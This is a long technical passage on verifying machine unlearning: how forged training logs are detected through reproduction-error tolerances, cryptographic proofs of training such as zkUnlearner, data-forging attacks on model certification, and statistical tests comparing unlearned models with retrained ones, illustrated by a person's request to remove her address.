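Baluta replaced a checkpoint with an approximate forgery and continued training, which led to a different final model. Even differences of $10^{-14}$, caused by adding numbers in a different order, grew into visible divergence over five epochs. This is good evidence against treating an approximate forgery as the same training run. But Jia and colleagues had found that honest recomputations also diverge, so a different final model is not a sign of cheating, and the verifier has to compare individual steps.

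### How large honest errors are

Suliman and colleagues consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the verifier does not have the original hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 0.1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0, but doing the subtraction first leaves 0.1. The order can change between two runs of the same step because software for graphics processors (GPUs) often uses auto-tuning, which runs quick speed tests and picks the fastest routine.

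Detection can be described as a game between a verifier and a forger. The verifier trains a model, saves every checkpoint and picks a step at random. The forger must supply a different batch for that step, using only valid examples, such as images with permitted pixel values. The verifier recomputes the step with this batch on their own hardware and accepts it if the result matches the saved checkpoint within a set tolerance. An informed verifier sets the tolerance no higher than the errors they have observed in honest recomputations.

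Suliman and colleagues measured these errors in four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights: a fully connected network trained on census-style tables, two convolutional networks trained on images, and a transformer trained on film reviews. They recomputed each training step ten times and recorded the largest distance from the original checkpoint as the error. In 32-bit precision, the largest errors were about $10^{-6}$, and only the transformer reached that level. Changing the batch size from 50 to 2,000 altered the errors by at most a factor of ten, and larger networks did not consistently have larger errors.

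Precision and hardware made more difference, as the results for LeNet on MNIST show.

| Setting | Largest reproduction error |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, same GPU | $10^{-8}$ |
| 32-bit, different GPU | $10^{-7}$ |
| 32-bit, auto-tuning off, same GPU | 0 |
| 32-bit, auto-tuning off, different GPU | $10^{-6}$ |
| Mixed precision with float16 | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Mixed precision with bfloat16 | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ |

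Float16 and bfloat16 are 16-bit number formats that speed up training. Bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits than float16. The zero in the table supports Baluta's claim that an exact match is possible on the original hardware, but turning off auto-tuning made the match worse on a different GPU.

These measurements can be compared with the forging error of about $10^{-6}$ that Thudi and colleagues reported for LeNet5 with batches of 1,000. At that batch size, honest errors were about $10^{-8}$ on the same GPU and $10^{-7}$ on a different one. If the set-ups are otherwise comparable, the forging error was 10 to 100 times too large to pass as noise.

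### How large forging errors are

The forging error depends heavily on how much of the batch the developer replaces. When Suliman and colleagues replaced entire batches, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest errors for every network, in both 32-bit and float16 training. In bfloat16 they were about 100 times larger. A careful verifier could therefore easily reject a log forged to deny training on most of a dataset.

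Ilse Brandt's request involves only three documents. If one example in a batch of $b$ has gradient $g$ and its substitute has gradient $g'$, the forging error is

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\lVert g - g' \rVert$$

In these experiments the learning rate $\eta$ was 0.01. With a batch of 2,000, the difference between two gradients is multiplied by $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so they must differ by less than 0.002 to keep the error below $10^{-8}$. With a batch of 100, they must differ by less than 0.0001.

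Finding a substitute for the disputed example may be easy late in training. An example that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so another example with an equally small gradient can take its place. Early in training, the gradients are large and point in many different directions, and the search often finds no good substitute. Suliman and colleagues found that the forging error closely followed the loss on the disputed example, while similarity between the images did not predict it. In 32-bit training with batches of 2,000, the errors from single-example forgeries were between about ten and nearly 100,000 times the honest error. Forgeries came closest in bfloat16 with batches of 100, where their errors were about the same size as honest ones or ten times larger.

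Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks cannot fool an informed verifier. The evidence is strong for whole batches. To catch a forger who replaces a single document, the verifier relies on the forger failing at some steps, since the forger must find a convincing substitute in every epoch if the document appears once per epoch.

The verifier must also look at the right steps. Suppose the newsletter appears once in each of 200 epochs, and the verifier recomputes 1 per cent of all steps, chosen at random. The sample has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one forged step. If only the forgeries in the first 20 epochs are bad enough to stand out, the chance of including one of those is 18 per cent. The verifier would do better to recompute more of the early steps with the same effort.

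### Exact forgeries with impossible pictures

A forger who could match a gradient exactly would not have to worry about the tolerance. Suliman and colleagues construct such batches by changing the pixels of a real batch while keeping its labels. Let $P$ be the table of changes, with one column for each of the $b$ pictures and one row for each of the $d$ pixels. It has to satisfy

$$W_1^{\top} P = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P D_1 = 0$$

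$W_1$ holds the weights of the first layer, and $D_1$ holds the error signals that reach that layer for each picture. The condition on $W_1$ keeps the first layer's output unchanged, so the outputs of all later layers are unchanged too. The condition on $D_1$ makes the pixel changes cancel out in the first layer's average gradient.

With $d_1$ units in the first hidden layer, these conditions give $d_1 b + d_1 d$ equations for $db$ unknown pixel changes. A system with more unknowns than equations has infinitely many solutions, which explains the earlier condition $db > d_1(d+b)$. For a network with 8 hidden units, Suliman and colleagues forged a batch of 32 handwritten digits with an error of about $10^{-7}$.

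The verifier would still reject this batch because image files don't allow its pixel values. Rounding them to permitted values would change each one by up to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gradients would generally no longer match. Trying every combination of permitted values is infeasible even for modestly sized images. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method exists, but they have not proved it.

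### Choosing a tolerance

A verifier who has measured the errors in honest logs on only one GPU can easily reject an honest log from another. Suppose the verifier uses an RTX 4090 and sets the tolerance for LeNet at $10^{-8}$. An honest log from a Tesla V100 may have errors of $10^{-7}$, or $10^{-6}$ with auto-tuning off, and the verifier would reject it. Raising the tolerance to $10^{-6}$ would fix this, but would also admit forgeries that the lower tolerance catches.

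Other attacks exploit the tolerance directly. Suliman and colleagues describe one by Fang and colleagues in which the developer invents a series of closely spaced checkpoints and reports a tiny learning rate. Each update is then so small that the next checkpoint is within the tolerance, whatever data the log lists. In the one-weight model, a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ would require about 200 million checkpoints to get from 0 to 1.99, which ought to make any verifier suspicious. With a looser tolerance, the log could be much shorter.

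Reproducing training more exactly would ease this trade-off. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that exactly reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. If verifiers can extend this to every operation in a training step, they could demand an exact match without owning the same hardware as the developer. Baluta's zero tolerance would then be much more practical than it was when Suliman and colleagues objected to it.

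### How rare substitutes are

The experiments test particular attacks, so a better search might still succeed. Dixit and colleagues approach the problem from the other side by estimating how many substitutes there are to find. The forging set of a data point consists of all points whose gradients are within $\varepsilon$ of its own. Under their assumptions, its volume shrinks at least as fast as

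$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

up to a constant factor. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of a data point, such as the number of pixels in an image. The number $r$, which is smaller than $d$, comes from a matrix that describes how the gradient varies with the data. Roughly, it counts the independent directions in which a data point can move without changing the gradient much. Formally, it is the dimension of the space spanned by the matrix's right singular vectors with small singular values.

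Dixit and colleagues derive $r = 2$ for linear regression, so the exponent for ten inputs is 4. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 then shrinks the bound from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$, ignoring the constant. If $r$ were 8, the exponent would be 1 and the same change would shrink the bound only tenfold. The bound is therefore strong only when most changes to the data affect the gradient. The value of 2 for linear regression doesn't show that $r$ is small for a large neural network.

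The theorem assumes that data points vary continuously within a bounded, convex region, that the loss is twice continuously differentiable, and that the loss and its gradients meet regularity conditions. An extension covers losses that are smooth almost everywhere, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough and a further separation condition holds. Dixit and colleagues also assume that the data distribution is not degenerate, so it cannot concentrate on a few points. They need this assumption to get from a small volume to a small probability of drawing a substitute by chance.

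Dixit and colleagues accept that a forger can succeed by searching deliberately for data instead of drawing it at random. They argue that the search would have to use highly atypical data, which statistical tests on the batches could reveal. Such tests may catch a forger who designs data to avoid the excessive errors that natural data would probably leave. Near-copies could pass both the error measurements and the statistical tests, since they can be both accurate and natural.

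### Does the bound apply to text?

Dixit and colleagues hope their framework will help analyse large language models. But these models read text as sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. There are only finitely many token sequences up to a given length, and a finite set of points has no volume. A forging set with a tiny volume could therefore contain many real texts or none.

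Duplicates violate the theorem's assumption that the distribution is not concentrated on individual points. Suppose that three in every million documents in a web collection are exact copies of the parish newsletter. A random draw then finds a perfect substitute with a probability of three in a million, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The continuous bound therefore does not carry over to such a collection, though this is an inference from the theorem's assumptions. A different bound might hold for texts without close copies, but whether a useful version exists for text remains an open question.

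Discrete text could also make forging harder, because a forger can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token. Rare tokens may make a forgery especially easy to detect. A language model has a separate set of input weights for each token, and in basic stochastic gradient descent a batch without the token leaves them unchanged, provided the model does not also use them to produce its output. If these weights changed in the logged checkpoint but no document in the batch contains the token, the log must be wrong. This resembles the logistic regression case in which Kong and colleagues proved forging impossible. However, many models split unusual names into common pieces that other documents also contain, and a near-copy of the newsletter would contain the same tokens.

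Near-copies are at least visible in the log. *zkUnlearner* proposes flagging examples that are suspiciously similar, because they could serve as substitutes. If a developer replaces the newsletter with a copy from another website, an auditor who searches the listed documents for Ilse Brandt's address will find the copy. Brandt can then ask the developer to remove it too.

### What an auditor needs

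All these detection methods require a detailed log. The game that Suliman and colleagues describe uses every checkpoint. For a network with 5.75 million weights, saving 10,000 checkpoints at four bytes per weight takes about 230 gigabytes. Saving the same number for a model with 70 billion weights would take 1,400 terabytes, even at two bytes per weight. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that recomputing every step may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data.

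The log must also start from random weights. Otherwise a developer could first train on the three documents, present the resulting weights as the starting point, and keep an accurate log from then on. Every logged step would pass the check, even though the documents had already influenced the model.

An auditor who has only the final weights cannot use these results, because there are no training steps to recompute. Cryptographic proofs of training may let an outsider check the training history without seeing the data, but they also require evidence from the training process.

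Even with a complete log, an auditor can check only how the model was trained, not whether it lacks a particular piece of knowledge. If one step has an error 10,000 times larger than honest recomputation can explain, the log does not correctly describe that step. Ilse Brandt then has good reason to distrust the developer's account of the data, but the model may never have learned her address. If every step passes, she has good evidence that the developer did not train on the three documents, but the model may still have learned her address from the newspaper article about her garden, which an honest log would list among its batches.

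## What a proof of the training procedure establishes

To check a training log, an auditor has to read the developer's data and recompute steps from its checkpoints, and few companies will share either. Cryptographic proofs can confirm that a developer ran a computation correctly without revealing the data or the model. This matters for unlearning because Thudi and colleagues conclude from forging that only the procedure can be audited.

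### Unlearning as something a developer does

Thudi and colleagues propose defining unlearning by the algorithm rather than by the weights it produces. Under their definition, the algorithm must have the properties needed to remove the influence of the forget set, and the developer must give evidence, which outsiders can examine, of having run the algorithm correctly.

Differential privacy gives guarantees about the algorithm that analyses a dataset, because no one can tell from the dataset alone what someone might infer from it. Certified unlearning also needs a guarantee about the algorithm. An outsider therefore still needs evidence that the developer ran the certified algorithm and not one that takes less compute.

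Verifiable computation, which lets one party prove to another that a program ran correctly on particular inputs, could supply the evidence. If the proof covers exact arithmetic, a verifier no longer has to tolerate reproduction error, so a developer cannot keep the old checkpoints and pair them with batches that only approximately reproduce them.

But the developer can still train on forged data and prove that the training took place. In the one-weight example, a developer who has trained on (1, 2) fifty times can work out the fifty substitutes, train on them in the right order and prove every step. The proof is sound, and the second run did not use (1, 2). Yet the developer could choose those substitutes only by knowing what training on (1, 2) does to the weight at each step.

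Thudi and colleagues therefore call for a further mechanism to control what information enters the computation, such as restrictions on where the data came from, but they leave the details to later work. They also doubt two simpler rules. A ban on altering logs fails because the developer can create a new log, and a rule that developers train only once would be hard to enforce.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

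To make a commitment, the developer feeds the data and some random digits into a public function and publishes the short result. Nobody can work out the data from this result, and the developer cannot later claim to have committed to different data.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, Anna could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers the friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

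To apply this to training, the developer writes the update rule as a long series of additions and multiplications. In the one-weight model, the developer commits to the old weight 0, the example (1, 2) and the new weight 0.2, and proves that the update rule, applied to the example, turns the old weight into the new one. The verifier learns that some committed example produces this update, but not what the example or the weights are. A proof of training chains such steps together, from the starting weights to the final model.

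### How zkUnlearner proves a deletion

*zkUnlearner* applies this method to exact unlearning in a setting where several data owners supply records to one developer. Suppose the parish supplied its newsletter and now wants to withdraw it on Ilse Brandt's behalf. The developer has already published commitments to every owner's data and to the original model.

The parish privately sends the developer a mask, a list with one bit for each of the parish's records, 0 for the newsletter and 1 for everything else. The developer publishes a commitment to the mask, which the parish checks and signs. Owners who want nothing removed sign for masks of all ones, so the developer cannot quietly drop their records.

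Then the developer retrains with the masks built into the update rule. If $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$ and $b_i$ is its bit, the rule becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\sum_i b_i\, g_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

With the records (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 3), the one-weight model has gradients of $-2$, $-2$ and $-3$ at $w = 0$. Masking the second record gives $(-2 + 0 - 3)/2 = -2.5$, the average of the other two gradients. Finally, the developer publishes a commitment to the new model and a zero-knowledge proof that this masked training produced it.

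If another owner later makes a request, the developer combines the new masks with the old ones so that a 0 can never turn back into a 1. The newsletter therefore stays out of all later retraining under the scheme.

An earlier system by Eisenhofer and colleagues moved a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each deleted record to a public list, which revealed how many records had been deleted and where they had been in the dataset. Masks hide both. They also leave the committed dataset unchanged, so the developer cannot add new records after a request. But the developer apparently has to keep the newsletter to produce the proofs, which is hard to reconcile with a legal right to have data deleted.

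### Random batches and replicas

A masked dataset does not prevent forging if the developer can still choose the batches. Deleting one of 1,024 records leaves about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ possible batches of ten. *zkUnlearner* removes this choice with a verifiable random function, which uses a secret key to turn an input into a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. The developer can then use only the 103 batches per epoch that these numbers determine.

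The paper proves that this makes a successful forgery much less likely, but it doesn't prove how unlikely, because that depends on the model, the data and the permitted error. The inputs to the function also have to be fixed in advance, or a developer could try several sets of numbers and keep the most convenient one.

To catch replicas, such as a second copy of the newsletter, the developer must also prove before each update whether the gradient of any record in the batch lies within a set distance of the newsletter's gradient. This check flags suspicious records, but it is unclear what the developer should do with them. Removing them may infringe the rights of whoever supplied them, and a malicious data owner could use deletion requests to get other people's records removed. The distance may also be hard to set late in training, when many unrelated records have gradients close to zero and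 so close to one another.

### How far proofs of training reach

*zkUnlearner* reports low overhead because the models it tests are tiny. For the larger one, a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, the proof of a single step with a batch of 50 took 0.94 seconds on a desktop processor. For linear regression with four inputs, the proof took 0.37 seconds and the replica check took another 0.62. Verification took 0.2 seconds, and the proof was 192 bytes. Masking increased the number of constraints in the proof by at most about 1.6 per cent.

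Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so proving a 78,000-step run of this small network, like the run in the proof-of-learning experiments, would take about 20 hours. The experiments did not include a complete retraining run.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference (the use of a finished model) because training runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected performance figures for four earlier systems. The figures were measured on different hardware, and the times exclude separate commitment steps.

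| System | What the proof covers | Weights | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training of a logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof | Differentially private training of a logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZkAudit | One training step of an image classifier | 3.5 million | 5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step of an image classifier | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |

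At Kaizen's speed, proving 78,000 training steps one after another would take more than two years, even for a network less than a thousandth the size of a 13-billion-weight language model.

Work on language models has so far concentrated on fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the steps of low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, were carried out correctly. It reports experiments on models with up to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that a model came from a public starting point, a declared training program and a committed dataset. It also claims that such proofs are already feasible in practice.

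Neither system's proof covers the original training. If Ilse Brandt's three documents were in the base model's training data, even a flawless proof that fine-tuning did not use them does not help her. A training log has the same gap if it starts from weights the documents have already influenced.

### Data chosen to pass an audit

Other cryptographic certificates concern a model's behaviour. A provider commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that the model reaches, say, 95 per cent accuracy on a set of audit examples. Some schemes also require a proof that the provider trained the model correctly.

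A 2025 abstract, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*, describes how a provider can satisfy such a scheme and still deploy a bad model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. A provider who knows the audit examples in advance can construct training data so that an honest training run produces a model that answers those examples correctly and others incorrectly. In one experiment, the model scored over 99 per cent on the audit set and under 30 per cent on fresh examples from the same source. An insurer could use this attack to pass an accuracy audit with a model that wrongly rejects most claims.

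Every proof in this attack is valid, because the provider cheats only in choosing the data, which the training proof takes as given. Luck and colleagues also made the forged data pass standard statistical tests that compare it with the audit data. Of nine published schemes they examined, three were vulnerable and three more would be if the audit used public data. Most of their experiments use decision trees, with only preliminary results for neural networks, so they don't show how easily someone could carry out the attack with a large language model. But the same reasoning applies to the comparison with 500 questions about where people live, because a developer who knows the questions can prepare for them.

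Luck and colleagues remedy this by making the provider commit to the model before the auditor draws the examples. With 10,000 independent examples, the measured error then has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of being within two percentage points of the true error. This protects well against a model that is bad on average, but much less against one that reveals a single address. If only one question in a million makes the model reveal the address, 10,000 random questions have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a question.

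Liang and colleagues use the same order for language models. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor picks some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. Liang and colleagues call this a "proof of training", but it does not cover the training run, which they think would take too much computation to prove. They estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They reached these estimates by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs.

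An auditor could use this to obtain the model's loss on a sentence containing Ilse Brandt's address. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model had memorised the sentence. An ordinary loss would be evidence that it had not, but the model might still give the address when prompted in another way. Liang and colleagues themselves warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance or safety.

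### From the proof to the model's knowledge

A complete proof of training from random starting weights would establish that the developer trained the committed model on the committed data and no other data. This is strong evidence for the provenance claim. Users also need to know that the committed model is the one answering their questions, which the developer can show with a separate proof for each answer.

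The developer may still have chosen the data with the help of an earlier model. Suppose the old model, which knows Ilse Brandt's address, writes thousands of letters, and some of them mention it. The new dataset omits her three documents but includes these letters, and the proof of training on it is valid. Committing to the dataset before training any model on it would rule this out for that dataset, but not for a later one.

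Luck and colleagues suggest that independent people could sign their own records, so that the developer could prove that each record came from a single real person. This is one way to provide the control over sources that Thudi and colleagues asked for, and it would also prevent the developer from duplicating records. Luck and colleagues have not worked out an efficient version or proved that the scheme is secure against forging in general. A signature also shows only who supplied a record, so the newspaper could sign its article about Ilse Brandt's garden even though the article contains her address.

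The replica check might also miss that article, because it compares gradients, not meanings. A news story and a membership list can give the same address in such different words that training on them changes the weights in quite different ways.

The proof establishes premise 1 of the developer's inference but not premise 2, that a retrained model lacks the knowledge. Premise 2 depends on the remaining data, which a zero-knowledge proof makes harder to check because the verifier in *zkUnlearner*, unlike the reader of an open training log, never sees the documents. ZkAudit partly addresses this. According to the survey, it lets the developer prove the training and then answer an auditor's further queries with proofs. An auditor could in principle ask whether the address occurs in the committed data, but a search for the exact words would miss a document that describes the house without giving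 its number.

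## What training randomness does to the comparison

A valid proof of training shows that a model came from one retraining run. A second run of the same procedure on the same data would have produced a different model. "The retrained model" therefore refers to a distribution of possible models, and each retraining run draws one model from it.

### Where retraining noise comes from

The one-weight model shows how the starting weight and the order of the data affect the trained model. Suppose the remaining data are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the developer trains on each of them once with a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from 0, the weight ends at 0.32 if (1, 2) comes first and at 0.38 if (2, 1) comes first. Starting from 0.1, it ends at 0.374 or 0.434, respectively. If the procedure picks one of the two starting weights and one of the two orders at random, retraining produces each of these four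 models a quarter of the time.

A random seed determines both choices, but fixing the seed does not identify one correct retrained model. Shuffling a shorter list of documents with the same seed generally gives a different order, so retraining without Ilse Brandt's three documents does not repeat the original run with only those documents skipped. No seed is better than any other for showing what would have happened without them.

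Arithmetic adds noise that the seed does not control. When Jia and colleagues recomputed a full run with the same starting weights and batches, it still ended up far from the original.

The distance between the released weights and those of one retrained model is therefore not very informative. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, add that two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, because renumbering the units in a layer rearranges the weights without affecting the output. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, instead measure how close the distribution of unlearned models is to that of retrained models.

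If training involves no randomness, the distribution of retrained models is a single point, and even a tiny difference distinguishes an unlearned model from a retrained one. Radić and colleagues allow for this by also running the unlearning algorithm on the retrained model, with an empty forget set, so that it can add noise to both models. Suppose unlearning gives a weight of 0.38 and retraining gives 0.32. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 is added to each, the means of the two distributions are only one standard deviation apart, so the distributions overlap heavily. The average difference is still 0.06, but it is hard to detect from any one model. Randomness in retraining can hide leftover influence from the forget set in the same way.

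### Reachable and probable models

Forging shows only that training without the forget set could produce the same weights, whereas certified unlearning compares how often unlearning and retraining produce them. This difference is the best reply to the forging argument, because weights that retraining could produce may still be extremely improbable. In the one-weight example, a random shuffle of the fifty substitutes would reproduce the forged checkpoints only about once in $3 \times 10^{64}$ attempts.

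Suppose training with Ilse Brandt's three documents produces a model that contains her address in 90 per cent of runs. Retraining without them produces such a model in 1 per cent of runs, when a run happens to piece the address together from other sources. A developer who ignores her request can truthfully say that retraining might have produced the same model. But ignoring requests produces models that contain the address 90 times as often as retraining does. With $\delta = 0$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least $\ln 90$, about 4.5, which is far too large for a useful certificate.

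The rejoinder from Thudi and colleagues is to reweight the sampling of batches until the probabilities match too. Let $B$ be a forging map from $D$ to $D'$, and let $P(x)$ be the probability of drawing the sequence of batches $x$ when training on $D$. The developer then draws each sequence $\tilde{x}$ from $D'$ with probability

$$P'(\tilde{x}) = \sum_{x:\,B(x) = \tilde{x}} P(x)$$

In words, a substitute sequence inherits the combined probability of all the sequences it can replace.

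Suppose a dataset has three records, and each training step draws one uniformly at random to update a single weight. Two identical records each add 1 to the weight and the third subtracts 1, so the weight goes up in two thirds of the steps on average. If the developer has to delete one of the identical records, the other copy can replace it in every step that drew it. To keep the weight's distribution unchanged, the developer must then draw the remaining copy two thirds of the time.

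If the procedure instead draws every remaining record equally often, as the original training did, the weight goes up in only half of the steps. After 100 steps, the weight is at least 18 in about 96 per cent of the original runs but in only about 4 per cent of the retrained ones. An auditor who can sample both procedures will soon notice the difference, so the rejoinder fails if the sampling rule is fixed before the deletion request arrives and retraining has to follow it.

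Some definitions accept any reference algorithm that has no access to the forget set, not just the original procedure. The reweighting also fails under these definitions if one reference algorithm has to work for every possible request. Suppose the deleted record had been a twin of the one that subtracts 1. The same two records would remain, but the weight would have gone up in only a third of the original steps. The remaining records alone therefore don't determine whether to draw the one that raises the weight two thirds or one third of the time, and the sampling weights work only because they contain information about the deleted record.

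The reply would work against a definition that fixed the dataset and the forget set but allowed any reference algorithm, since the developer could then build the right answer into the reference. Triantafillou and colleagues fix the dataset and the forget set, and call their definition weaker for that reason, but their reference is retraining with the original algorithm, so the developer cannot do this.

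With a large dataset, the two distributions may be close even under a fixed rule. If two of a million records are identical, deleting one hardly changes training. A developer who does nothing then comes close to meeting the definition, and rightly so, because retraining without the deleted record would produce much the same models.

### Testing one released model

Certified unlearning compares procedures, but people usually want to know about the one model the developer released. Suppose an auditor scores models by how strongly they prefer Ilse Brandt's real address to similar invented ones. Retrained models' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer's unlearning procedure leaves some knowledge behind, so the models it produces have scores with mean 1 and the same spread.

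The auditor wants to wrongly fail at most 5 per cent of genuinely retrained models, so the released model fails only if its score is above 1.645. Scores from the second distribution, for models with leftover knowledge, exceed this about 26 per cent of the time. The auditor therefore misses the leftover knowledge in roughly three cases out of four.

Passing such a test is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. If the auditor starts out thinking the procedure is as likely to work as to leave this much knowledge behind, a pass lowers the probability of leftover knowledge only from 50 to about 44 per cent.

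Training more models for comparison helps very little. It gives the auditor a better estimate of the average retrained score, but the released model still has only one score, which includes random variation from its own training run. The table assumes that the auditor already knows the standard deviation.

| Retrained models | Models from the unlearning procedure | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
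| 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 1 | 24% |
| 100 | 1 | 26% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 26% |
| Unlimited | 4 | 64% |
| Unlimited | 9 | 91% |

The last two rows require the developer to repeat the original training and the unlearning several times. The auditor then learns a lot about what the procedure does on average, but the model people use may still be unusual.

More questions can help if the noise in their answers is largely independent. If the developer has to remove 100 unrelated facts and each score shifts by 1, the average shift will be clear even in a single model. Asking for Ilse Brandt's one address in 100 different ways measures more precisely how well this model knows it, but averaging the answers doesn't remove the effects of the training run they share.

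The detection rate also depends on how noisy retraining is. If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the same shift would be detectable about 13 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.5, 64 per cent of the time. A developer with a noisy training procedure can therefore pass more easily than one with a stable procedure, even if both models retain the same amount of knowledge on average.

Hayes and colleagues found that an attack's verdict can depend on the randomness of a single run. They trained 100 image classifiers on data that included the same picture and then made each one unlearn it, varying only the order of the batches. The attack estimated the probability that the picture had been in the training data at above 0.9 on average, but it reached the wrong verdict on ten of the 100 models. An auditor who examined one of those ten would have concluded that the model had never been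 trained on the picture.

### Choosing among honest retrainings

So far the developer has released whichever model the procedure produced. But a developer can also train several models and choose one. Suppose that 1 per cent of honest retrainings keep some behaviour that the deletion was supposed to remove. The chance that at least one of 100 retrainings keeps it is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

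A developer who wants to keep the behaviour therefore has a 63 per cent chance of finding it within 100 attempts, and about a 95 per cent chance within 300. The chosen model is a retrained model with no forged batches in its training log, and the developer could supply a valid proof of training for it.

This procedure is still not equivalent to retraining once. It releases a model with the behaviour 63 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of at least 4.1 when $\delta = 0$. An auditor would notice this by repeating the entire process, including the selection, but not by checking the one run the developer discloses.

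Selection can also defeat the 5 per cent test. Models with leftover knowledge pass it 74 per cent of the time, so a developer who is allowed to try twice and show the auditor the better result passes 93 per cent of the time. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because many developers train several versions and keep the one that performs best, which favours the unwanted behaviour if that behaviour tends to go with better performance.

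Fully retraining a large language model 100 times would cost too much, but repeating a short fine-tuning run is much cheaper. The auditor could limit the developer's ability to pick a favorable run by supplying the random seed after the developer has committed to the data and all the settings. The developer would also have to account for abandoned runs, because otherwise they could keep asking for new seeds until they liked the result.

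### Estimating $\varepsilon$ from mistakes

An auditor who can sample many models from both procedures can estimate $\varepsilon$ by devising a test that labels each model "retrained" or "unlearned". Let $a$ be the probability that the test mislabels an unlearned model, and $b$ the probability that it mislabels a retrained one.

The models labelled "retrained" form one of the sets $S$ that the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition covers. A retrained model falls into this set with probability $1 - b$, and an unlearned model with probability $a$. The definition therefore requires $1 - b \le e^{\varepsilon} a + \delta$. Applying it to the models labelled "unlearned" gives $1 - a \le e^{\varepsilon} b + \delta$. Rearranging both gives a lower limit on $\varepsilon$:

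$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{1 - \delta - b}{a},\ \ln\frac{1 - \delta - a}{b}\right\}$$

Triantafillou and colleagues use this formula with measured error rates in place of $a$ and $b$. Suppose an auditor has 100 models of each kind, and the test mislabels 5 of the unlearned models and 40 of the retrained ones. With $\delta = 0$, the estimate is $\ln(0.6/0.05)$, or about 2.5. Because the true error rates may be higher than the measured ones, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.5, provided they chose the test before seeing these models. That is enough to refute a developer's claim that $\varepsilon$ is 1.

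Even a test that makes no mistakes on these 200 models would not prove that $\varepsilon$ is infinite. Each true error rate could still be a few per cent, so the auditor could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3.3.

The same experiment cannot confirm that $\varepsilon$ is small. Suppose the test labels exactly half of each group "retrained", and so appears unable to tell the groups apart. The true rates could easily be 56 and 44 per cent, which would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.24 for this test alone, so the experiment cannot support a claim that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

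A bigger obstacle is that the definition covers every possible set of models, while an auditor can only try some tests. Imagine that a particular prompt reveals the address in one of every 1,000 unlearned models and in one of every million retrained models. With $\delta = 0$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 6.9 to permit this difference. But an auditor with 100 unlearned models has only about a 10 per cent chance of having one that reveals the address, and must also think of the prompt. A $\delta$ above 0.001 would also permit the difference, so the auditor has to know both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ to judge a certificate.

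Finite testing can therefore refute a claim of closeness by finding one set of models whose probabilities differ too much. To establish closeness for all sets, the developer needs a mathematical proof about the procedure they actually used, including any selection.

### A competition with 512 models on each side

A 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS applied this kind of estimate on a large scale. The 1,121 teams started with a classifier that guesses people's ages from photographs and had to make it forget roughly 2 per cent of its training pictures. The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

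For each forgotten picture, Triantafillou and colleagues recorded the confidence that every model assigned to the correct age group. They then tried many ways of separating the two sets of numbers with one or two cut-off points, and kept the largest estimate of $\varepsilon$. An entry received points for each picture, and the points halved with every additional 0.5 of $\varepsilon$.

The later report increased the number of models to 1,024 on each side. Its most thorough version repeated the whole comparison twenty times with new models, which takes 20,480 retrainings. Several of the leading entries scored better than the existing methods in the comparison. But some pictures came close to the experiment's maximum estimate, roughly 6, under all twelve methods the report examines. A good average score can therefore hide pictures that no method removed well.

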